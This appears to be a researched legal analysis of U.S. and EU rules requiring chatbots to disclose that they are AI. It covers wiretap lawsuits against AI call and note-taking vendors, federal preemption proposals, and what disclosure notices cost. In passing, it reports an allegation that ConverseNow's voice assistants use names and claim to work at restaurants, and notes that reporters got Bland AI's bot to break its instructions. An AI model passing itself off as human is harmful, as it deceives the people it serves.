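Washington's companion chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good candidate for the strictest American state law on AI disclosure, because it requires repeated notices, forbids the chatbots it covers from claiming to be human, and lets users sue. No state's law is the strictest on every point, however. Washington's compares with Article 50 as follows.

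| Point | Article 50 | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of the AI system | Whoever offers the chatbot to the public |
| Systems covered | Nearly any AI that converses directly with people | Companion chatbots, not customer service |
| First notice | By the first interaction | At the start |
| Reminders | No fixed interval, but likely to be necessary for companions | Every three hours, or every hour for minors |
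| If the AI is obvious | No notice needed | Notice apparently still needed |
| Claiming to be human | No express ban, but the guidelines require disclosure when someone asks | Banned |
| Who enforces | National authorities or the AI Office | Attorney general and users |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | Set by general consumer law |

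Article 50 covers far more conversations than Washington's law, which exempts a large bank's support chatbot. In Europe, that chatbot needs a notice unless its use of AI is obvious. New Jersey's law comes closer to Article 50's coverage for online sales. Unlike California's AB 1609, Article 50 doesn't give customers a way to reach a human.

For companion apps, Washington's law is more precise than the European guidelines. A company can program a reminder every three hours and prove that it did so, whereas a European authority and a provider could reasonably disagree about how many reminders an evening of affectionate conversation needed. The guidelines are flexible enough to cover a lonely user who might need a reminder after 20 minutes, but they are harder to enforce.

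The remedies differ most for an individual user. Suppose a companion app never tells its users that it is an AI. Someone in Seattle could sue the company under Washington's law, while someone in Munich could complain to an authority and wait for it to investigate. The authority could impose a fine much larger than the damages most users could win, but the user in Munich would receive none of it.

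## Do recording laws already govern conversations with AI?

Recording laws already govern conversations with AI to some extent. Federal judges in California have let several lawsuits go forward under CIPA, the state's recording law, against companies whose AI answers or transcribes conversations. A similar suit in Illinois, brought only under the Federal Wiretap Act, failed. Much depends on whether the law treats the company that supplies the AI as a separate listener, and a caller can't learn that just from being told she is talking to an AI.

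### A company can't wiretap its own call

Courts don't apply section 631, CIPA's ban on intercepting communications in transit, to the parties themselves. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the defendant had taped his own phone conversation and played it to other people. A California appeals court found no violation because someone on a call always knows that the other person is listening. The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to a website in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit* (2025).

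A participant who secretly records a conversation can violate section 632 of the California Penal Code, but a plaintiff who sues under section 631 has to show that a third party intercepted the conversation.

In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had asked someone to listen in on a phone call with her ex-husband without his knowledge. The California Supreme Court held that her permission wasn't enough, because he hadn't given his.

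When a restaurant hires a software company to answer its phone, the software could be like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, so that only the restaurant and the caller are parties to the call. But if the software is like the listener in *Ribas*, the software company needs the caller's consent too.

### The extension test and the capability test

Judges have mostly used two tests to decide this. Under the extension test, a vendor that only handles data for its client is treated as an extension of the client. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) concerned FullStory software that let Noom replay visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on its website. FullStory kept the data on its own servers, but the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that it used the data for itself. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*.

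Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) preferred this test for similar software, reasoning that Section 631's separate clause on using intercepted information would add little if a vendor had to use the information to count as an interceptor. The judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* never considered what the listener meant to do with what he heard.

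| What the vendor does with calls | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them for its client and can't use them otherwise | Tool | Tool |
| Could train its own AI on them but doesn't | Probably a tool | Third party |
| Trains its own AI on them | Third party | Third party |

The tests give different results only for the vendor in the middle row. The capability test seems closer to the privacy interest in *Ribas*, since the intrusion happens when the stranger listens, whether or not he later uses what he heard. But it is unclear what would make a vendor incapable of using the data. A software company that holds readable transcripts could train on them even if its contract forbids it, so a business may not be able to tell in advance whether its vendor counts as a tape recorder or an eavesdropper.

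Plaintiffs often avoid this problem by alleging that the vendor does use the calls, and they quote its own website to support the allegation.

### Verizon, pizza and meetings

The California rulings below all came on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If the case goes forward, the plaintiff still has to prove those allegations.

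Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service and first reached a virtual agent that Google supplied. He alleged that when a human took over, Google's software stayed on the line, transcribing the conversation and suggesting replies. In June 2024, in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his complaint on grounds unrelated to consent. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services, and she found that Google had been acting as Verizon's agent. She let Ambriz amend his complaint but doubted that he could fix the problem.

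The amended complaint also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. In February 2025, Lin adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warned AI vendors that the ability to use the calls might be enough for a case to proceed, regardless of actual use. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes Lin as saying she was "required to accept the allegations" as true.

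Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card number. The voice came from software made by ConverseNow, which operates in more than a thousand restaurants and, according to its website, learns from millions of conversations a month. Taylor alleged that nobody had told her ConverseNow was on the call.

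In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Taylor's claims in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* She chose the capability test, but the claims might well have survived the extension test too, because Taylor had also alleged that ConverseNow used the calls to improve its products.

ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because its software was talking to Taylor, an argument FullStory couldn't have made. Illston disagreed because callers dial Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. ConverseNow also argued under section 632 that nobody has a confidentiality interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Taylor replied that she cared about her card number and address, and Illston thought these were enough for now to make the call confidential.

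Taylor also alleged that ConverseNow's assistants give themselves names and claim to work at the restaurant. That would be a problem under many AI disclosure rules, but her wiretapping claim didn't depend on it. The claim would have been much the same if the voice had said it was an AI but hadn't mentioned ConverseNow.

The third ruling concerned AI note-takers, which transcribe and summarize meetings. Otter.ai's bot can join a video call at one account holder's request. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff, had no account and said another participant's bot had recorded him. Otter argued that it works for whoever invites it. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter keeps conversations and uses them to develop its own AI, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive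 Dismissal* (2026).

Lee dismissed other claims. O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that general invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, not for those who just called their conversations "sensitive." O'Connell also writes that the court "held" that a note-taker vendor can be liable as an eavesdropper, but "held" is too strong for a ruling on allegations. Otter could still win by proving that the participants consented or that it doesn't use their conversations as the plaintiffs claim.

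An Otter bot at least appears in the meeting, but Granola, another note-taker, captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes its website as advertising that other people "won't know it's there." A lawsuit filed in July 2026 cites that advertising against Granola. According to Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, Granola can notify other participants, but the complaint alleges that customers have to turn this on. Customers on some plans can also opt out of letting Granola use their meetings to improve its models, a choice that a participant without an account doesn't have.

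### The dental clinic in Illinois

Megan Lisota phoned her dental clinic several times to ask about appointments. The clinic, Tru Family Dental, used a phone system that its services company, Heartland Dental, had bought from RingCentral. Lisota alleged that RingCentral's AI transcribed and analyzed the calls as they happened, and that RingCentral used them to improve its products.

On 13 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*. Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that secret listening was a real enough injury for Lisota to sue. But the Federal Wiretap Act excludes interceptions by a provider of communication services "in the ordinary course of its business." Lisota argued that a phone company doesn't need AI to connect calls. Jenkins replied that RingCentral sells a phone system that analyzes calls as well as connecting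 them, so it couldn't provide its service without listening.

Jenkins treated training the AI as incidental to that service, while judges in California have treated the same practice as evidence that a vendor is acting for its own benefit. The two views answer different legal questions, but they describe the vendor's conduct in ways that are hard to reconcile. Under Jenkins's reasoning, a provider can also expand what counts as its ordinary business by advertising more surveillance as a feature. She did recognize a limit, distinguishing earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising.

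Lisota amended her complaint, but Jenkins dismissed it again on 24 July, this time with prejudice, so Lisota can't refile it (Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*).

### Did one-party consent make the difference?

Lisota lost on grounds other than one-party consent, which Jenkins discussed but left open, partly because it wasn't clear who had answered the phone. If Heartland's staff had answered, Heartland was a party and could consent to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's own staff had answered, someone would have had to show that the clinic had consented, perhaps through its contract with Heartland.

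California law has an exception similar to the one that defeated Lisota. Ambriz lost in 2024 because of an exemption for telephone companies, even though CIPA requires everyone's consent. Exceptions for communications providers have therefore stopped cases under both an all-party law and a one-party law.

But consent would probably have been Lisota's next obstacle. If Taylor had sued over her pizza order under federal law alone, it would hardly have mattered whether ConverseNow was a tool or a third party, because Domino's had arranged for ConverseNow to take its calls and so one party had apparently consented. ConverseNow could also have argued more convincingly that it was a party itself. Jenkins noted that under the federal act, someone who takes part in a call is a party even if the caller meant to reach somebody else, which is nearly the opposite of Illston's reasoning about Domino's.

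If Lisota had called a clinic in California and sued under section 631, the clinic's consent alone would not have been enough. Her claim that RingCentral trained its AI on the calls would probably have made RingCentral a third party under the capability test, though the company could still have invoked the telephone company exemption.

The extension and capability tests therefore matter mainly under all-party laws. Illinois is an all-party state, but Lisota didn't sue under its law, so her case doesn't show how an all-party state other than California would treat an AI vendor. In *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, Farley and Saladrigas (2026) expect future suits to cluster where plaintiffs can add a state claim. They also describe *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a court in a third federal district adopted the capability test for call-analysis software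 in November 2025.

Federal one-party consent has an exception for interceptions made to commit a crime or a tort. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the people suing Otter rely on this exception. The complaint against Granola explicitly ties it to state law, alleging that the company can't rely on its customer's consent because it violated CIPA and other laws. If courts accept this, breaking an all-party state's rule could also make a company liable under the federal act, which allows $10,000 in statutory damages.

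Lee found the theory plausible enough for the Otter case to continue, according to O'Connell. One objection to it is that a note-taking company records meetings to sell transcripts and improve its software, not to commit a tort. Another is that the wrongful act is supposed to be separate from the interception.

### Other ways these cases fail

To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman whose clicks and mouse movements Microsoft's software had recorded on a pet supply website, because she hadn't shown a harm like those for which courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits. Courts have since continued to require plaintiffs to describe the disclosure of "highly offensive" information, according to *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026). A call to a doctor should meet that standard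 more easily than a question about opening hours.

*Popa* may move some lawsuits to state court instead of ending them, because state courts can have looser standing requirements. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why a woman who sued the voice AI company SoundHound in California state court made no federal claim.

A plaintiff can also lose later in a case for lack of evidence. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse in a case about its website chat. The plaintiff had shown at most that Converse's vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). So even if the ability to use a conversation makes a vendor a third party, a plaintiff still has to prove the interception. That should be easier with a voice agent, which has to process what a caller says in order to answer.

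Some all-party laws may not cover people's interactions with computers. In *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), the highest court in Massachusetts considered software that tracked people browsing two hospitals' websites. It held that the state's 1968 wiretap law did not clearly cover web browsing, as opposed to conversations and messages between people. Because the law carries criminal penalties, the court resolved the doubt in the hospitals' favor. Michael Hyde was convicted under the same law for secretly recording the police. A typed conversation with an AI resembles both browsing a website and messaging a person, and *Vita* doesn't settle which it resembles more.

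### From customer service to ChatGPT

The law firm Baker Botts counted two chatbot wiretap cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025, among 284 AI lawsuits and enforcement matters against companies that use AI. It relied on federal court dockets, selected litigation trackers and enforcement databases, so it probably missed cases in state courts. Even so, 30 is far fewer than the thousands of recent CIPA lawsuits, most of which are over website tracking.

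Newer suits concern websites that people visit specifically to use a chatbot. In May 2026 Saje Lim, a Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on the ChatGPT website sent users' queries to Meta and Google (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google*, 2026). Eight days later Amargo Couture, another Californian, who had asked ChatGPT about health and money, filed a similar suit on behalf of users across the United States, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*.

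In these cases the alleged eavesdroppers are Meta and Google, while OpenAI is the company the users meant to contact. The users presumably knew that ChatGPT was an AI, so an AI label would not have alerted them to the alleged eavesdropping. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, lists Grok, xAI's chatbot, among the new targets and suggests that the Otter ruling offers clues to how courts might treat such claims. The comparison is imperfect because Otter's software listened to people talking to each other, while a chatbot's user is talking to the software.

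### What should the greeting say?

Suppose the Californian phones a company in Georgia about a wrong charge, and the company is large enough for California's AB 1609 to apply. The company hires an outside firm, here called Acme, to run its voice agent, and Acme also trains its AI on the calls. The greeting could include any of these sentences.

| Sentence | Reveals the recording? | Reveals the AI? | Reveals Acme? |
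|---|---|---|---|
| "We record this call." | Yes | No | No |
| "You're speaking with an AI assistant." | No | Yes | No |
| "Acme runs the assistant and uses your call to improve its AI." | Only by implication | Yes | Yes |

A customer who hears only that the company is recording may still think the voice is human, and the company would violate AB 1609 if a reasonable person would think so too. If the company tells her only that she is talking to an AI, she could guess that it is processing her words, but not that anyone will keep them. Baker Botts similarly warns that complying with the disclosure duties in California's companion chatbot law doesn't provide the consent that wiretap laws require.

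Even together, the first two sentences don't tell her about Acme. A similar omission is the basis of the suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered the plaintiff's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard that the call "will be recorded," but argues that this didn't tell her an outside AI company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes.

The announcement should weaken her claim against SoundHound under section 632, which covers only confidential calls. But section 631 has no confidentiality requirement, and a caller who agrees to let Chipotle record may not have agreed to let SoundHound listen. Farley and Saladrigas think the standard recording notice may not be enough in such cases. Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes (2026) point out in *AI Transcription Tools* that California courts accept implied consent from adequate notice, so the dispute is likely to be about what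 an adequate notice must mention.

A cautious company could use all three sentences, then tell the customer how to reach a human, as AB 1609 requires. The greeting would take about 15 seconds. It might not need to name Acme, since "an outside company" would reveal another listener, but no ruling described here settles that. The company could also forbid Acme to use the calls for itself, as Charfoos and colleagues recommend, though a judge applying the capability test might ask whether Acme would still be able to.

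The timing of the disclosure also matters. Holland & Knight reports an allegation that SoundHound's servers receive a call before any human greets the caller. If Acme's software reads the greeting, Acme is already on the line when the customer learns about it. The company should make sure the software ignores anything she says until the greeting is over.

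## Will federal law replace the state AI disclosure rules?

Federal law probably won't replace the state AI disclosure rules soon. By early December 2026, the Trump administration had spent a year attacking state AI laws, but Congress had passed no statute displacing them. The leading House bill deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and wouldn't affect whether a chatbot has to identify itself as AI. If Congress does act on disclosure, the states' role will depend on whether it lets them set stricter rules, as it did for recording, or mostly bars them from doing so, as it did for junk email.

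### What Congress did about junk email

The Federal Wiretap Act of 1968 let states keep stricter recording laws. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, by contrast, supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages," except to the extent that the law prohibits "falsity or deception" in a message.

CAN-SPAM took effect on 1 January 2004, the same day a California law was due to start requiring companies to get people's consent before emailing them advertisements, unless they were already customers. CAN-SPAM displaced that requirement before it could apply, and lets companies email people advertisements until they opt out. It also displaced rules in some states that made advertisers put "ADV:" at the start of the subject line. CAN-SPAM generally requires advertisers to identify an advertisement as one, but lets them choose the wording.

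CAN-SPAM's exception for deception left the states some power, but courts have disagreed about how much. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected claims under Oklahoma law over small inaccuracies in emails advertising cruises, because the emails clearly identified the sender. But in *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that its state's email law covers any false or misleading subject line, such as one that wrongly says a sale is about to end. The Washington law gives recipients $500 per email, while CAN-SPAM doesn't let ordinary recipients sue.

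A similar law for chatbots would override some state disclosure rules and leave others in place. Maine's would probably remain in force because it applies only when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer. New Jersey's is more like the "ADV:" label, since it requires a notice on every online sales bot, even when no one would be misled.

### The executive order of December 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Fewer senators probably wanted to protect those laws than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes a moratorium, attributed the moratorium's defeat to how its supporters had drafted it to fit the budget rules.

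President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which gave several officials tasks that could affect disclosure rules.

| Official | Task | Could it affect a chatbot notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Yes, if the notice rule is arguably unconstitutional |
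| Commerce secretary | Identify "onerous" state laws and deny those states some broadband funding | Yes, especially if the rule may compel speech |
| FCC chairman | Consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" | Possibly, though the phrase suggests information about models |
| FTC chairman | Explain when federal law displaces state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | Probably not |
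| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | Yes, except for child safety rules |

The child safety exemption limits only what the advisers could ask Congress to preempt. Nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a child safety law, such as New York's new ban on chatbots that pose as a child's real friend.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws. The states seem to agree. Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* describes many of them still pursuing new legislation, including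 companion chatbot laws, after the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws.

The FTC carried out its task by drafting a policy statement, and in July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the proposal. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado's act, its argument doesn't apply well to disclosure rules, because the administration objects that some states make AI give false answers, and a chatbot that says it is an AI is giving a true one.

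A First Amendment challenge would be more promising, since a disclosure rule compels speech. It would probably work better against hourly reminders than against a single sentence at the start of a chat.

### Utah and Colorado

The administration has also lobbied against state bills. In February 2026 it wrote to oppose an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House. The bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so the dispute apparently didn't end his political career. His bill covered frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and was separate from Utah's existing rule that a business must disclose its AI when a customer asks.

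The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the replacement, but they didn't stop Colorado from requiring disclosure, because Governor Polis signed the state's conversational AI law later that month.

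### Would the Obernolte–Trahan draft reach a chatbot notice?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

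A state law requiring a simple chatbot notice would almost certainly have survived. Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the offering and use of AI products among what states could still regulate. A shop can put "You're chatting with an AI" above its chat window without changing the model, so a law requiring that notice regulates how the shop offers the chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum also thought such laws would be easier to preserve than laws requiring changes to a model's training or design.

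Rules about what a chatbot may say are harder to classify. The draft's definition of "development" included training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably look at a law's practical effect. If a company could realistically obey a state law only by changing how it trains a model, the draft would probably override that law, even if the law was addressed to the chatbot's operator.

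He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban amounted to such a rule. California later won *Ross*, a case about pig farming, but the challengers there relied on the commerce clause, and no federal statute expressly displaced the state's law. A preemption clause from Congress would therefore give companies a much stronger argument than they have now.

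It is hard to tell whether Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human regulates AI development. A company could instruct a finished model never to make that claim, or filter its replies, without any new training. But *Wired*'s reporters easily got Bland AI's bot to break its instructions. If further training were the only reliable way to prevent such claims, the company could argue that Washington was regulating development.

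Bullock was unsure whether the draft would displace state laws on chatbots and child safety, including Idaho's, but he expected it to displace Colorado's new law on AI-assisted decisions. Lori Trahan's office gave much narrower examples: state laws on frontier safety, training data summaries and watermarking of AI-generated content.

### The narrower bill and the midterm elections

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The bill expressly lets states protect minors and regulate businesses that deploy AI, including through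 consumer protection law.

Failing to tell a customer that the voice discussing her account is artificial isn't a catastrophe of that kind, so the bill would leave chatbot disclosure to the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption clause as aimed at frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

The table compares four state rules under these proposals and the two older models, assuming a federal floor would be weaker than the state rule.

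| State rule | Floor like the Wiretap Act | Ceiling like CAN-SPAM | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine: notice if consumers could be misled | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| New Jersey: notice on every online sales bot | Survives | Displaced, at least where nobody is misled | Survives | Survives |
| Washington: reminder every three hours | Survives | Probably displaced | Probably survives | Survives |
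| Washington: no claiming to be human | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain | Survives |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, where it remained pending (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers after the November elections, and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

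On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that calls for "floor preemption," which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep more protective ones. The full text had not yet been released, according to Targeted News Service.

Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. That is easy for recording, because requiring everyone's consent is stricter than requiring one person's. If Congress set a floor for chatbot disclosure, the comparison could be difficult. Suppose federal law required one notice at the start of a chat. Neither that rule nor Utah's basic rule, which requires a truthful answer whenever a customer asks, would be stricter in every case. Utah's rule protects someone who missed the opening notice, but not someone who never thinks to ask.

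A federal floor would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, while a federal ceiling would need Democratic support. WLF (2026), from a legal foundation that favors free enterprise, concluded even before the elections that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise.

### Federal disclosure duties that Congress and the FCC have considered

Some federal proposals would add their own disclosure duty. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers using AI-generated voices disclose this at the start of the call. It doesn't seem to have adopted the rule. The proposal covered calls that businesses make, so it wouldn't help a customer who phones about a wrong charge, though it might if the company's AI called her back.

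A 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would help her more. It would require businesses to disclose when they use AI in customer service calls and to transfer customers who ask to a human agent in the United States. California's AB 1609 has a similar combination of requirements.

The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot proposals in Congress by June 2026. One of them, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. The version introduced in October 2025 would also require chatbots to tell users they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. An adult in Washington who chatted from 6:00 to 9:30 p.m. would see at least seven notices instead of the two that state law requires. Senator Marsha Blackburn has included a version of the act in a much broader AI bill.

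None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. The pending bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends.

### What federal law already requires

The FTC can already act against some undisclosed bots, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

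A company's own sales figures could help prove the second point. If disclosure cut its sales as sharply as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the company would have trouble arguing that customers didn't care. The first point is harder to prove for typed chatbots, which people often recognize without a label.

This standard applies in every state, but it is a weak substitute for a disclosure statute. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, and the commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban.

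The FTC Act also makes it awkward for the administration to attack disclosure rules. The FTC wants to use the Act's ban on deception against state laws, but that ban will often require a company to disclose that it is using a bot. A state law that requires the same disclosure hardly conflicts with the Act.

### The case for one rule

The main argument for a single federal rule is cost. The Trump administration argues that different rules in each state make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Legal research costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose it costs $2,000 to check each state's rules, or $100,000 for all fifty. That is one cent per customer for a company with ten million customers, but $10 per customer for a start-up with 10,000.

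A start-up can avoid much of this expense for disclosure, though, by showing everyone the same prominent notice. The argument is stronger for rules that require more than a notice. A companion app may have to check users' ages in one state, send hourly reminders in another and control what its chatbot says about itself in a third.

Supporters also want clarity. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform" standards over a "fifty-state patchwork," though he was talking about safety rules for frontier models. A federal chatbot rule could settle some uncertainties, such as whether a phone plan counts as "merchandise" in New Jersey, but it would probably create others. Courts are still interpreting CAN-SPAM's exception for deception more than twenty years after the law passed.

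A single notice might also be easier to recognize. This matters less for AI disclosure than it did for the FCC's recording tone, because people can understand "I'm an AI" without first learning to recognize it. But on phone calls, a uniform sentence would still help people who are half listening or don't speak much English.

### The case for letting states differ

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress has stalled. He told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake." States have indeed moved faster on chatbots. Twelve have passed companion chatbot laws, while Congress has several bills but no statute.

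Lori Trahan's office answered the worry about delay by saying that the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, which was meant to force Congress to return to the subject. But states couldn't have filled gaps in the meantime, and AI can change a lot in three years. Three years before this debate, hardly any business had a voice agent that customers could mistake for a person.

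States can also try out rules that Congress later copies. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's frontier safety law. He still wants a federal law on frontier AI, because he thinks the federal government has far more expertise and resources than any state for regulating the most advanced models. But he opposes broad preemption and would have Congress displace state laws one issue at a time.

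Enforcing chatbot notice rules takes much less expertise than auditing a frontier model, which requires specialists and access to the company's records. An investigator in Maine can check for a missing disclosure by opening a chat window. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." That is a reasonable test for any bargain, and a federal law that removed the states' chatbot rules and left only the FTC's general ban on deception would fail it.

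## Where does the comparison between recording and AI disclosure hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for typed customer service chats, where one sentence satisfies most state rules and seems to cost a company almost nothing. It is weaker for sales calls, where admitting to using an AI might lose customers, and weakest for companion chatbots, whose operators have to do much more than give a notice. The argument that companies will disclose AI everywhere, as many did with recording, has four premises:

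1. One short notice satisfies the strictest rule.
2. Giving the notice to everyone is cheap.
3. Companies can't easily tell which state's rule protects a customer.
4. Violations are expensive.

If all four are true, a company should disclose its AI even in states that don't require it.

### What one sentence can't do

A company that records calls has to announce one fact, once, before it starts recording. State AI rules differ in what companies must disclose, when they must disclose it, and what triggers the requirement, but a customer service chatbot can satisfy nearly all the rules that apply to it with a permanent label on the screen. The first premise therefore mostly holds for customer service chatbots.

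California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is an exception because it also gives customers a way to reach a human. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill mainly because of the cost of human support. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), software companies such as Salesforce and Zendesk are building transfers to humans into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. But every customer who accepts a transfer still takes an employee's time. A large company might therefore show its AI notice nationwide and promise a human within 15 minutes only to Californians.

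Telling users that they are talking to an AI is only a small part of what companion chatbot laws require. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, California's SB 243 requires this notice if a user could reasonably believe the chatbot is human or if the operator knows the user is a minor. Like the other companion laws, it also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mayer Brown adds that, for known minors, the operator must give a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual material. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

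### If a notice costs a dollar

In the recording example, 880,000 of a company's one million annual calls came from one-party states. Playing the notice on those calls as well cost about $37,000 and avoided $300,000 in expected liability.

Now suppose the company uses an AI voice agent and the states split in the same way over AI disclosure. Each notice loses $1 of profit margin, on average, because some customers hang up or buy less. The extra notices then cost:

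880,000 × $1 = $880,000

The expected liability is still $300,000, so the company saves about $580,000 a year by disclosing only where the law requires it. It loses the dollar in the strict states whether or not it discloses elsewhere.

Whether a notice would realistically cost $1 depends on how much the average conversation earns. In *Machines vs. Humans*, the 2019 sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, disclosure cut purchases by 80 percent. At that rate, a notice would cost $1 if the average conversation earned $1.25. The experiment with Chinese truck drivers found an 11 percent drop, but it measured responses, not sales. If purchases fell by 11 percent, the average conversation would have to earn about $9 for a notice to cost $1.

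A customer phoning about a wrong charge isn't buying anything, but the AI notice could still cost the company money if it makes her ask for a human. Suppose a call costs $5 when a human answers and 10 cents when an AI does. If the notice made an extra 7 percent of callers ask for a human, it would add an average of about 34 cents per call, which is roughly the point where telling everyone stops being cheaper.

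### Does a notice still lose that many sales?

The newest evidence suggests that an 80 percent loss is no longer realistic, at least for typed chats. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested an AI sales agent called Javo on 100 shopping, travel and service websites between May and September 2026. On every site, Javo introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant." On the 20 sites that also had human sellers, 11.26 percent of the people who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent for the human sellers.

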